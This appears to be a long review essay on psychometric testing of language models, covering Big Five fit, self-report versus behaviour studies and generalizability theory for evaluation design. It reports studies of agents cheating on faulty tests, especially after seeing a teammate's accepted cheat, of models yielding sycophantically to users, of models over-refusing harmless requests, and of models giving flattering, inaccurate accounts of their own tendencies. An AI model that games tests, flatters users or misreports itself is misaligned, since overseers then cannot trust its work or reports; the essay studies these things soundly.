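*The misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, argues that the strictest version of the Big Five model fits human data poorly because it assumes each item reflects only one trait. Real items usually reflect others as well. For instance, "Makes friends easily" may depend on agreeableness as well as extraversion. If so, the poor fit shows that the statistical model is too simple, and the traits may still exist.

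A fit index below 0.95 cannot by itself show that models lack personality traits, because most human samples also fall below 0.95. When invariance fails between two countries, researchers usually still find much the same traits in both, though some items work differently. In the models, by contrast, items grouped by whether agreeing with them raises or lowers the trait score, or four traits merged into one. Adjusting a few items would not solve either problem.

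The objection also doesn't apply to the evidence on bias, because comparing average scores on forward and reverse items doesn't require the strict five-trait structure. People pass this simpler test easily, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, even though their answers are a mediocre fit to the five-trait structure.

### Differences that a simple bias cannot explain

These results undermine most published personality profiles of models, but they do not show that models are all alike. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for differences without using a personality questionnaire. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, exciting or moral a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

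They then split every rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is what the models agree on, for instance that "funeral" is less positive than "holiday". The model term is a model's bias toward rating everything higher or lower. The model × word term is how far a model's rating of a particular word departs from what the other terms predict. Repeating each rating let the researchers separate this term from random noise.

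Suppose one model rates "storm" 8 and "violin" 4 for excitement, and another rates both 6. Both models average 6, so neither is biased relative to the other. But the first rates "storm" one point above the shared average of 7 and "violin" one point below the shared average of 5, while the second does the opposite. Kriegmair and Wulff call these departures machine individuality. They resemble the if-then patterns of the children at the summer camp.

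On average, the ratings the models agreed on accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance, and individual models' departures from them (the model × word term) accounted for 16.9 per cent. The share from departures ranged from 4.8 per cent for how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for whether it seems masculine or feminine. Chance would have produced less than 0.033 per cent. A model's departures on one scale were also 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own departures on the other 13 scales as from those of other models.

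This is compatible with the finding that only 3 per cent of the variance in Big Five scores lies between models. A questionnaire total averages a model's reactions to many items, so two models can have the same total even if they react differently to particular items. Researchers can still see these differences when they analyse each word separately.

Some of the 16.9 per cent may still be another kind of response bias, because the model term removes only a tendency to rate everything higher or lower. If the models on average rate one word 8 and another 2, a model that tends to give extreme answers may rate them 9 and 1. Its average for the two words is still 5, so both differences count toward the model × word term, even though they come from how the model uses the scale.

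The design also doesn't test the effect of context. The five repetitions used the same prompt, so they separate individuality from random sampling but not from the effects of the prompt's wording. Kriegmair and Wulff say it remains to be seen whether the differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything about how the models behave.

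## Whether test scores predict what a model does

A personality score is useful mainly if it helps predict what the respondent will do in other situations. Steady answers over repeated runs do not guarantee this, because a fixed prompt can produce them. Agreement between items does not guarantee it either, because it can come from a response bias. But suppose a model describes itself as cautious and also refuses more borderline requests than other models do, in conversations without a questionnaire. A habit of choosing high numbers would not cause those refusals. Prediction is the decisive test of a stable disposition because it requires something about the model to carry over from one setting to another.

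### The human standard

Mischel pointed out that even in people, a questionnaire predicts a single act poorly. Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites correlations from about 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and behavioural measures of the same trait. People's stated intentions predict their behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47 in a 2001 meta-analysis.

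If a trait score and a behaviour correlate at 0.20, the person with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour in 56 per cent of pairs, by the formula given earlier. At a correlation of 0.47, this rises to 66 per cent. Broad traits are still worth measuring, since long-term studies have linked Big Five scores to divorce, occupational attainment and mortality.

It is hard to show that models fall short of such a low standard. If the true correlation across models were 0.20, a study of 25 models could easily produce a correlation anywhere from −0.2 to 0.55. A single correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that models describe themselves less accurately than people do.

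### Three studies that found a gap

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. They then measured the models' behaviour with tasks from psychology, including a card game that rewards and punishes risk. About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from research on people, and chance would give 50 per cent.

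Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the models gave in to a user's opinion about as often as before. This is better evidence of a gap between self-reports and behavior than the correlations are. The study linked each questionnaire run to a task run only through matching settings, such as the system prompt and temperature. As with retests of a single model, the correlation between such runs could be near zero even if the model had a strong disposition.

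Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared different models instead of different runs. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

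The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity, which can hurt a candidate's chances. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism while their housing recommendations differed more by race.

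Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible, but they had usable task results from only 16 models and used only one task per construct. Counting stereotyped words in letters is also a narrow measure of sexism.

The third study used a measure closer to everyday chat. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 real questions and requests for advice, each with five possible replies. Human raters had earlier judged how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and the researchers used these judgments to identify the values and traits each reply reflected. For eight open models, they then ranked the values and traits by the average log-probability of the replies that reflected them.

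Two questionnaires measuring the same values or traits ranked them similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. Rankings based on the models' replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits. In people, however, questionnaire profiles helped predict which replies they would find similar to their own thinking.

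The probability of a reply is a noisy measure of a model's values because it also depends on length and phrasing. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token reply has a log-probability of −34.7 and a 60-token reply has −41.6, whatever the replies recommend. Song and colleagues still found the gap when they averaged per token, but unusual phrasing could hide some of a model's preferences.

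### A questionnaire written for models

All three studies used questionnaires written for people, and an item like "Am the life of the party" doesn't describe anything a language model does. Models might still describe themselves accurately when the items fit their behaviour. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about behaviours in which chatbots are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding unrequested disclaimers.

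The items covered 12 kinds of behaviour. For each, Contreras wrote 20 direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with a choice of four responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis to sort the direct statements into five groups, keeping 100 of the 240.

The questionnaire is highly reliable by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every group, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or above. The same five groups appeared in both halves of the runs. However, this reliability does not guarantee that the scores predict behaviour.

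To find out, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models a chance to show the five qualities, and collected five replies to each request from every model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies. Three AI models rated all 2,500, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Quality | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
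|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The upper limit is close to the human figure of 0.20 for a single act, but the comparison favours the models because each model's human-rated score was an average of many ratings (median 37) across about a dozen replies, which should be easier to predict than one act.

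Noise in the ratings cannot explain the result either. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so a perfect self-report could still have correlated with them at about 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings and the closest agreement between people and AI raters. Yet self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report score was far below average, and people rated it slightly above.

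Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71 per cent of the highest value the data allowed, but with 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras also compared the questionnaire's two formats, direct statements and scenarios about the same behaviours. These ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. The comparison involves no raters or free conversation, so the inconsistency is within self-report. Some of it may be noise, since each behaviour had only five scenarios.

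These results show that human vocabulary is not the whole cause of the gap, because the items described things chatbots do and the models still described themselves inaccurately. For Responsiveness, however, the raters may have judged something narrower than the questionnaire measured. Contreras took the behaviours from research on models but grouped the items by how the models answered them. Responsiveness therefore combined items from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour, but raters judged it with a single statement. This is less of a concern for Guardedness, which raters judged consistently.

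In the responsiveness row, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. A developer who checked the models with AI judges alone would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons.

### Specific intentions and separate conversations

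Kocielnik and colleagues instead replaced the questions about broad traits, because such traits predict specific acts poorly in people too. Their new questions are based on the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Each question names the act and the situation. For example, one asks whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, whereas a Big Five question would ask whether it is cautious.

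They tested 11 models on four tasks:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, some of which carried penalties.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, read a user's conflicting opinion and answered again.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and later reviewed that confidence.
- For implicit bias, it paired words for social groups with other words, which shows how far its associations follow stereotypes.

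Each task had two opposing policies. For sycophancy, these were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. A model rated its attitude and intention towards one policy, and the researchers scored how closely its behaviour followed that policy. They repeated this with 27 combinations of temperature, system prompt and random seed, which gave 54 pairs of scores per model and task. In half of the experiment, the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation, while in the other half it was in a separate conversation.

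The table shows average correlations between self-report and behaviour. The self-report measure is attitude for the honesty task and intention for the other tasks. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of conversation matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
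| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

How well a score predicts behaviour clearly depends on the type of questionnaire. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 when implicit bias is left out. For the same three tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, and two of those had the wrong sign.

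### A shared cause or an earlier answer

A correlation between test scores and behaviour within one conversation can arise in two ways. Training may have given the model a tendency that affects both its self-report and its behaviour, which the researchers call a common cause. Alternatively, answering the questionnaire may change the behaviour that follows. For example, if the model has just answered that it will judge independently, that answer is still in its context when the user disagrees with it, and may prime it to keep its position. Running the task in a new conversation removes the earlier text but keeps the weights and settings the same, so a correlation that remains is better evidence of a common cause.

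The sycophancy results fit the priming account. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in both kinds of conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever gave in to the user when tested after the questionnaire in the same conversation, but gave in 75 to 100 per cent of the time when tested in a separate one. A safety test that put the questionnaire first would have found almost no sycophancy in these three models.

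The experiment cannot show whether the model's own answers primed it, because reading several questions about independent judgement might alone have had the same effect. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a question about a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it.

The result for implicit bias was different because the questionnaire hardly affected the behaviour. The models associated social groups with stereotyped words to about the same degree in both kinds of conversation. By contrast, the sycophancy task measures how a model responds to pressure in earlier text, so other text in the conversation can easily change the result.

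The negative correlation for implicit bias is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to research in which people who tried to suppress a bias sometimes showed a stronger one. A simpler reading is possible, because the 54 pairs of scores fall into two groups, one for each policy. Suppose a model's ratings are 4.8 out of 5 for intending to categorise without bias and 2.0 for intending to follow quick intuition, but its associations are strongly stereotyped every time. Its behaviour always matches the policy with the lower rating, which produces a strong negative correlation even if the stated intention did not make the bias any worse.

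The same structure means that 54 pairs contain much less information than 54 independent observations. A correlation near 1 or −1 may mainly show which of two policies a model endorsed and which one it followed. That is useful, but it does not show that finer differences in self-report predict finer differences in behaviour.

The correlation varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 in the same conversation and 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The other nine models had no reliable positive correlation in separate conversations. For one of them, Qwen3-235B, the average fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

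Some results were inverted even under the easiest conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53 in the same conversation, with −0.73 for honesty and −0.40 for sycophancy, and Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged −0.11. For implicit bias, the inversion was strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.97) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.95), and small or absent in three models, including GPT-4o mini. Kocielnik and colleagues think safety training may have changed the Claude models' statements about bias more than their associations. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

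Giving the models personas did not restore the correlation between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it. With 30 different personas, self-reports did become more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task.

### The same model in company

Other agents' work can change a model's behaviour as much as a questionnaire can. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone, but 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. The weights were the same, so the rate for agents working alone would have predicted the rate in a team very poorly. Claude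 Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the effect was not universal.

### Why self-reports predict so little

Poor tests explain part of the gap between scores and behavior. Within a conversation, questions about specific intentions worked much better than the Big Five. The answer format also matters. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with the choices they made. Agreement improved substantially when models could say they had no preference while stating their values, but the correlation fell to about zero or below when they could also decline to choose in the choice task. Better questions do not solve the problem, since items written for models failed in Contreras's study and most of the correlations for specific intentions did not hold in a new conversation.

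There is stronger evidence that models learn in training how an AI assistant should describe itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. For sycophancy, for example, a model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects. For each model, the researchers then correlated the estimates with the measured rates across situations.

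When the researchers gave models only a description of the situation, the average correlation between the models' answers about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their behaviour. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. A model's answers about itself therefore contained almost nothing specific to that model.

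Models answered differently in one respect when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. For harmful behaviours, models that saw only a description gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The three most capable models were no better at identifying their own tendencies than smaller ones, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

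Song and colleagues' results suggest how training could produce tidy questionnaire scores. Models could usually identify which trait or value a standard item measured, but almost never could for the replies to everyday questions. The researchers then reworded the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewording, the Big Five traits explained 24 per cent of the variation in item scores, down from 49 per cent.

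For values, they also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. On the original items, tuning raised the share of variation that the intended value explained from 42 to 61 per cent. On the rewritten items, it stayed at 45 per cent. The sample is small, but the results fit the idea that training teaches models to give suitable answers to questions they recognise.

A more radical explanation is that models have no stable dispositions to report. The results on sycophancy and cheating support this for some behaviours, since both changed almost completely with the context. But it cannot be true of all behaviour, because human and AI raters in Contreras's study agreed fairly well about which models were more guarded, and the association task gave nearly the same results in every conversation. Models do differ in lasting ways, but their self-reports mostly don't reflect these differences.

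A stable preference may also fail to affect behaviour that seems closely related to it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated seven models' preferences from forced choices and used the estimates to predict new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the text written for the more valued outcome in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to work hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could notice.

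Zhou and Ackerman's result concerns one way a preference might matter, as a reward for effort. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences predicted which donations models recommended and which requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences seem to predict behaviour better when the task is itself a choice between similar options.

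Finally, the behavioural measures are often weak. Many studies use one artificial task per trait, and a model's behaviour in a card game may be a poor guide to how it handles risk when it gives financial advice. If a task measures the wrong thing, a low correlation doesn't show whether the self-report is accurate. This objection applies strongly to Han and colleagues' study and somewhat to Jung and colleagues', but much less to Contreras's result for guardedness, where the ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong link. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-descriptions were flattering and interchangeable, which makes training the best-supported explanation for the self-reports' failure, though nobody has yet shown this by changing only how a model learns to talk about itself.

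## How to measure a model across many prompts and contexts

A language model's test score depends on the wording, the task and the conversation as well as on the model, whether the test asks the model to describe itself or records what it does. Lee Cronbach and several colleagues developed generalizability theory to separate similar influences on people's scores. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes it as a theory of "multifaceted errors" and dates its first article to 1963. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers associate the theory with a 1972 book, which grew out of work the group had done mainly in the 1960s.

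Classical test theory combines all differences between a score and the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that term by source, such as the wording or the context. Each source is called a facet, and the researcher states which conditions of each facet would have been equally acceptable. Gleser and Rajaratnam call a respondent's average over all these conditions the universe score.

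*Beyond classical metrics* stresses that reliability in this theory is always relative to a stated set of conditions. Researchers therefore ask over which prompts and contexts a personality test's scores for models generalise, rather than whether the test is reliable. The universe score is still defined as an average, so it need not correspond to any trait, as Borsboom warned of true scores.

### Two coefficients

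Suppose researchers test several models in the same contexts and repeat each test a few times. Each score then has four parts besides the overall average:

score = overall average + M + C + MC + E

M is how far the model differs from other models in general, and C is how far the context raises or lowers every model's score. MC is how far the context shifts this model's score beyond that shared change, and E is the noise between runs. If all models sound more cheerful in vlogs than in news articles, that difference is part of C. If one model becomes far more cheerful in vlogs than the others do, the extra increase is part of MC.

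With n contexts and r runs in each, the reliability of a ranking of the models is

ranking coefficient = var(M) / (var(M) + var(MC)/n + var(E)/(nr))

The context term is missing because every model faced the same contexts, so C moves all of them equally and leaves their order alone. It matters when someone uses the score as a level:

absolute coefficient = var(M) / (var(M) + var(C)/n + var(MC)/n + var(E)/(nr))

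The absolute coefficient can never be higher than the ranking coefficient. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares scores from seven AI providers' models, recommends the absolute coefficient for fixed thresholds and for comparing magnitudes across studies that used different models. For example, a rule that bars any model scoring above 4 on manipulativeness would require the absolute coefficient, because a change of context could raise every model's score above 4.

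### Joy and surprise

An experiment in the appendix of Trhlik and colleagues provides figures for these formulas. Nine models wrote on 100 topics in the five contexts described earlier, from a bare request to a vlog script, and each model produced 500 texts per context. A classifier, a program that estimates how strongly a text expresses an emotion, scored each text, and the researchers subtracted the score of a reference text that GPT-5.2 wrote on the same topic. They then averaged the results for each model in each context and split the variance of these 45 averages.

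For joy, 9 per cent of the variance was between models, 71 per cent between contexts and 21 per cent in the interaction of the two. For surprise, the shares were 48, 43 and 9 per cent. The analysis used averages of 500 texts, so it has no separate noise term, and any remaining noise is included in these shares.

The ranking coefficient for joy is therefore 9/(9 + 21), or 0.30, from one context and 9/(9 + 21/5), or 0.68, from five. The table shows the other results.

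| Emotion | Ranking, one context | Ranking, five contexts | Absolute, one context | Absolute, five contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

A ranking of these models by surprise in news articles would probably stay fairly similar in another context, but a ranking by joy would not. To reach a ranking coefficient of 0.8, researchers would need ten contexts for joy but only one for surprise. To reach an absolute coefficient of 0.8, they would need 41 contexts for joy and five for surprise.

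The shares are rounded, which is why those for joy add up to 101, but rounding could move the coefficient of 0.30 only to between 0.28 and 0.32. A larger source of uncertainty is that Trhlik and colleagues do not say whether the shares are estimated variances, as the formulas require, or sums of squares, a simpler breakdown that counts some of the interaction towards the models' share. If they are sums of squares, the ranking coefficients fall to about 0.13 and 0.42 for joy and 0.80 and 0.95 for surprise.

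The same appendix reports Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings agree, which allows a rough check on the one-context coefficients in the table. W is 0.50 for joy and 0.90 for surprise. With five rankings, the average pairwise rank correlation is (5W − 1)/4, which gives 0.38 for joy and 0.88 for surprise. Both are close to the table's coefficients, so the contrast between the two emotions is reliable even if the exact figures for joy are not.

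The differences behind these rankings were also tiny. Across all the emotions and personality traits in the experiment, the median distance from the reference texts was 0.3 percentage points. So although a coefficient of 0.96 for surprise means the models keep their order, a reader might not notice the differences between them.

Finally, Trhlik and colleagues picked the contexts by hand, and the result for joy depends heavily on one of them. The models' joy ranking in vlog scripts had a correlation near zero or below with their rankings in the other four contexts. The average across all ten pairs of contexts was 0.38, so the six pairs without the vlog must average about 0.6 or more. The models' joyfulness would have looked much more stable without the vlog.

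### Why more runs cannot replace more contexts

In both formulas, r divides only the noise. A researcher who stays in one context can therefore remove all the noise without reducing the interaction. The table uses the shares for joy and an invented noise variance of 20 for a single text.

| Contexts | Runs in each | Total texts per model | Ranking coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
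| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Ten texts in ten contexts rank the models far better than a thousand texts in one.

Like a retest correlation, both coefficients need several models. For a single model, the same reasoning applies to the standard error of its average score, the typical distance between the estimate and the universe score:

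standard error = √(var(context)/n + var(E)/(nr))

Var(context) is how much the model's expected score varies between contexts. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points between contexts and 0.3 between runs in the same context. After 100 runs in one context, the standard error is still 0.50, but a researcher who looks only at the spread between runs will report 0.03. Using the same number of runs, with one in each of 100 contexts, reduces the standard error to 0.06.

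Lin suggests repeating a test until the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, nine runs would be enough. The interval applies only to the prompt used, so Lin asks for separate tests with other wordings.

### Choosing the numbers

Researchers usually choose a design in two steps. In a generalizability study, they run a small pilot that varies every facet and estimate how much variance each contributes. In a decision study, they use those estimates to calculate the coefficients for untested designs.

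Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through both steps with simulated data. Three models grade 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same grading instructions and five runs of each. In a personality test for models, the models take the place of the requests as the things being measured, and contexts and wordings are the conditions that vary.

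| Wordings | Grading models | Runs | Calls per request | Ranking coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but a score from one such run had a ranking coefficient of only 0.74 when other wordings and models were taken into account. Spreading four calls over two wordings and two models helped more than five repetitions did. Kishore chose the variances, so the table illustrates the method and is not evidence about any real model.

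Messing (2026) found the same waste in real data by applying this approach to a safety benchmark in which models judge other models' replies (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cut it by only another 5 per cent at 120 times the cost.

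Messing also reanalysed a leaderboard for AI agents. Its published intervals reflected only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

No single number of prompts is best for every test, because the sources of variance differ between tests. Wording contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in Messing's safety data, while small changes to instructions and labels changed the personality scores of open models a great deal. In the country rankings by Trhlik and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's rankings correlated at 0.985 on average between two wordings, compared with 0.924 between contexts. That test would gain more from extra contexts, while a questionnaire whose scores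 are sensitive to labels might gain more from extra wordings.

Response format can also be a facet. Trhlik and colleagues had one Qwen model choose between outcomes in different contexts. When the model wrote out its reasoning, 29 per cent of the comparisons between contexts showed a significant change in rank, compared with 19 per cent when it didn't.

Researchers also have to decide during the pilot which prompts are acceptable, because paraphrases that change the task inflate the measured error and near-identical ones make it too small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing tried a wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance linked to prompts from 2.7 to 70 per cent. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the required answer format. Kishore advises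 writing six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before collecting data.

Small pilots give very imprecise estimates. In Kishore's example, the variance in how strictly the three models graded was 0.077, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot with three contexts would have the same problem.

A high coefficient can also come from a bias that persists in every condition. Kishore's simulated graders rewarded long answers under all wordings, which made their scores look more dependable. Only a comparison with human graders revealed the bias. A model could similarly tend to choose high numbers in every context, so balanced keys are still needed when scores are averaged over contexts.

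### Which contexts, and what an average hides

The formulas treat contexts as a random sample. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains the same assumption for raters, where those in a study stand for an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. For trained raters, the assumption is not strictly true, but it is acceptable. It is harder to defend for contexts, because a school essay, a medical question and an agent deleting files are not interchangeable, and nobody has a complete list of contexts to sample from.

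Trhlik and colleagues chose contexts that differ in formality, audience and point of view, and they expect other writing tasks to fall near or between them. They acknowledge leaving out legal, medical and research texts. Yu and colleagues took their locations and life events from psychological studies of people, which is more systematic than inventing them. But a bar or a campus may matter much less to a chatbot than a change of user or software. A sample from records of real use would best support claims about typical behaviour, but outside researchers usually can't get one, and it would contain few rare situations.

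Researchers can avoid the problem by treating the contexts as fixed and limiting their claims to those contexts. The interaction then counts as part of what they want to measure, and the ranking coefficient for joy over the five contexts rises from 0.68 to nearly 1. In Kishore's example, treating the three graders as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those graders.

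Even a precise average can mislead. The table shows invented rates at which two models give in to a user who is wrong.

| Model | Coding help | Medical questions | Companionship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| B | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 25 per cent | 10 per cent |

The averages are equal, but a company building a companion app should prefer model A. The average also gives each context the same weight. If 80 per cent of conversations are about coding and 10 per cent about each of the others, model B's average drops to 4.4 per cent, making it look much safer than model A. For a safety decision, the worst context may matter more than either average.

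These estimates describe the model versions that researchers tested. New training could change a model's average score, its responses to particular contexts, or both, so coefficients from an old version can at best help researchers plan the next study. Retesting the new version in a few of the old contexts can reveal whether scores changed there, but it cannot show that scores in other contexts stayed the same.

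### Three kinds of claim

How much evidence a score needs depends on what someone wants to say with it.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| About one context | This version averages 3.4 when it answers the bare questionnaire | Repeated runs and equivalent wordings in that context |
| An average over stated contexts | It averages 3.1 over these 20 tasks | The list of tasks, how researchers chose and weighted them, and a standard error that includes differences between tasks |
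| A profile by context | It scores 3.6 in vlog scripts and 2.7 in news articles | Enough separate measurements in each context to show that the pattern recurs |

A claim about one context is the easiest to support, but it is the least informative about how the model behaves in use. Most published personality scores for models apply to only one context, even when the papers present them as describing the model in general. An average across contexts supports a broader claim, within the limits just described.

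A profile keeps the information that an average discards, and it resembles the if-then patterns described earlier. It needs a different design, because MC is now what researchers want to measure. The reliability of a model's reaction to one context is

var(MC) / (var(MC) + var(E)/r)

With the figures used for joy, this is 0.51 for one text per context and 0.91 for ten. More measurements per context greatly improve a profile, although they barely improve an average taken over too few contexts. The measurements should vary in topic and wording, or the profile may describe only one prompt. Profiles require many measurements and do not extend to untested contexts, but they are probably the most useful of the three for a model whose behaviour changes as much as the earlier studies found.

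Trhlik and colleagues recommend that researchers who make a general claim about a model state which contexts the claim is based on. Kishore's checklist includes the model's version, settings and date, which Lin also asks for. It also includes all wordings, the number of unusable replies, every variance estimate with its interval, and which facets the researcher treated as fixed.

### Competing programmes

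Researchers disagree about what to measure across these contexts. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) defines a field that studies AI systems with psychologists' methods, from questionnaires to behavioural observation. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats AI agents as subjects of measurement without assuming they are psychological subjects in the human sense.

Lin wants to adapt human tests and validate them again for models, and to require more evidence for more ambitious claims. A model that only sorts texts for a researcher has to agree with human coders. A claim about the model's own dispositions also needs evidence on the test's reliability, structure and relation to other measures. Researchers must intervene in the model's internals to claim that it shares a mechanism with the human mind.

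Lin also proposes that researchers call a measure "response-organization tendency" by default, and "conscientiousness" only after showing that it works the same way in people and models. This programme keeps a link to decades of human research, but the findings on response bias and on merged traits suggest that few existing questionnaires would pass that test.

Sühr and colleagues prefer to start from how models differ from each other. They admit that this leaves basic problems open, including what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pre-trained ones. They also see an advantage over psychology, because researchers can change one thing about a model's training or prompt and observe the effect directly.

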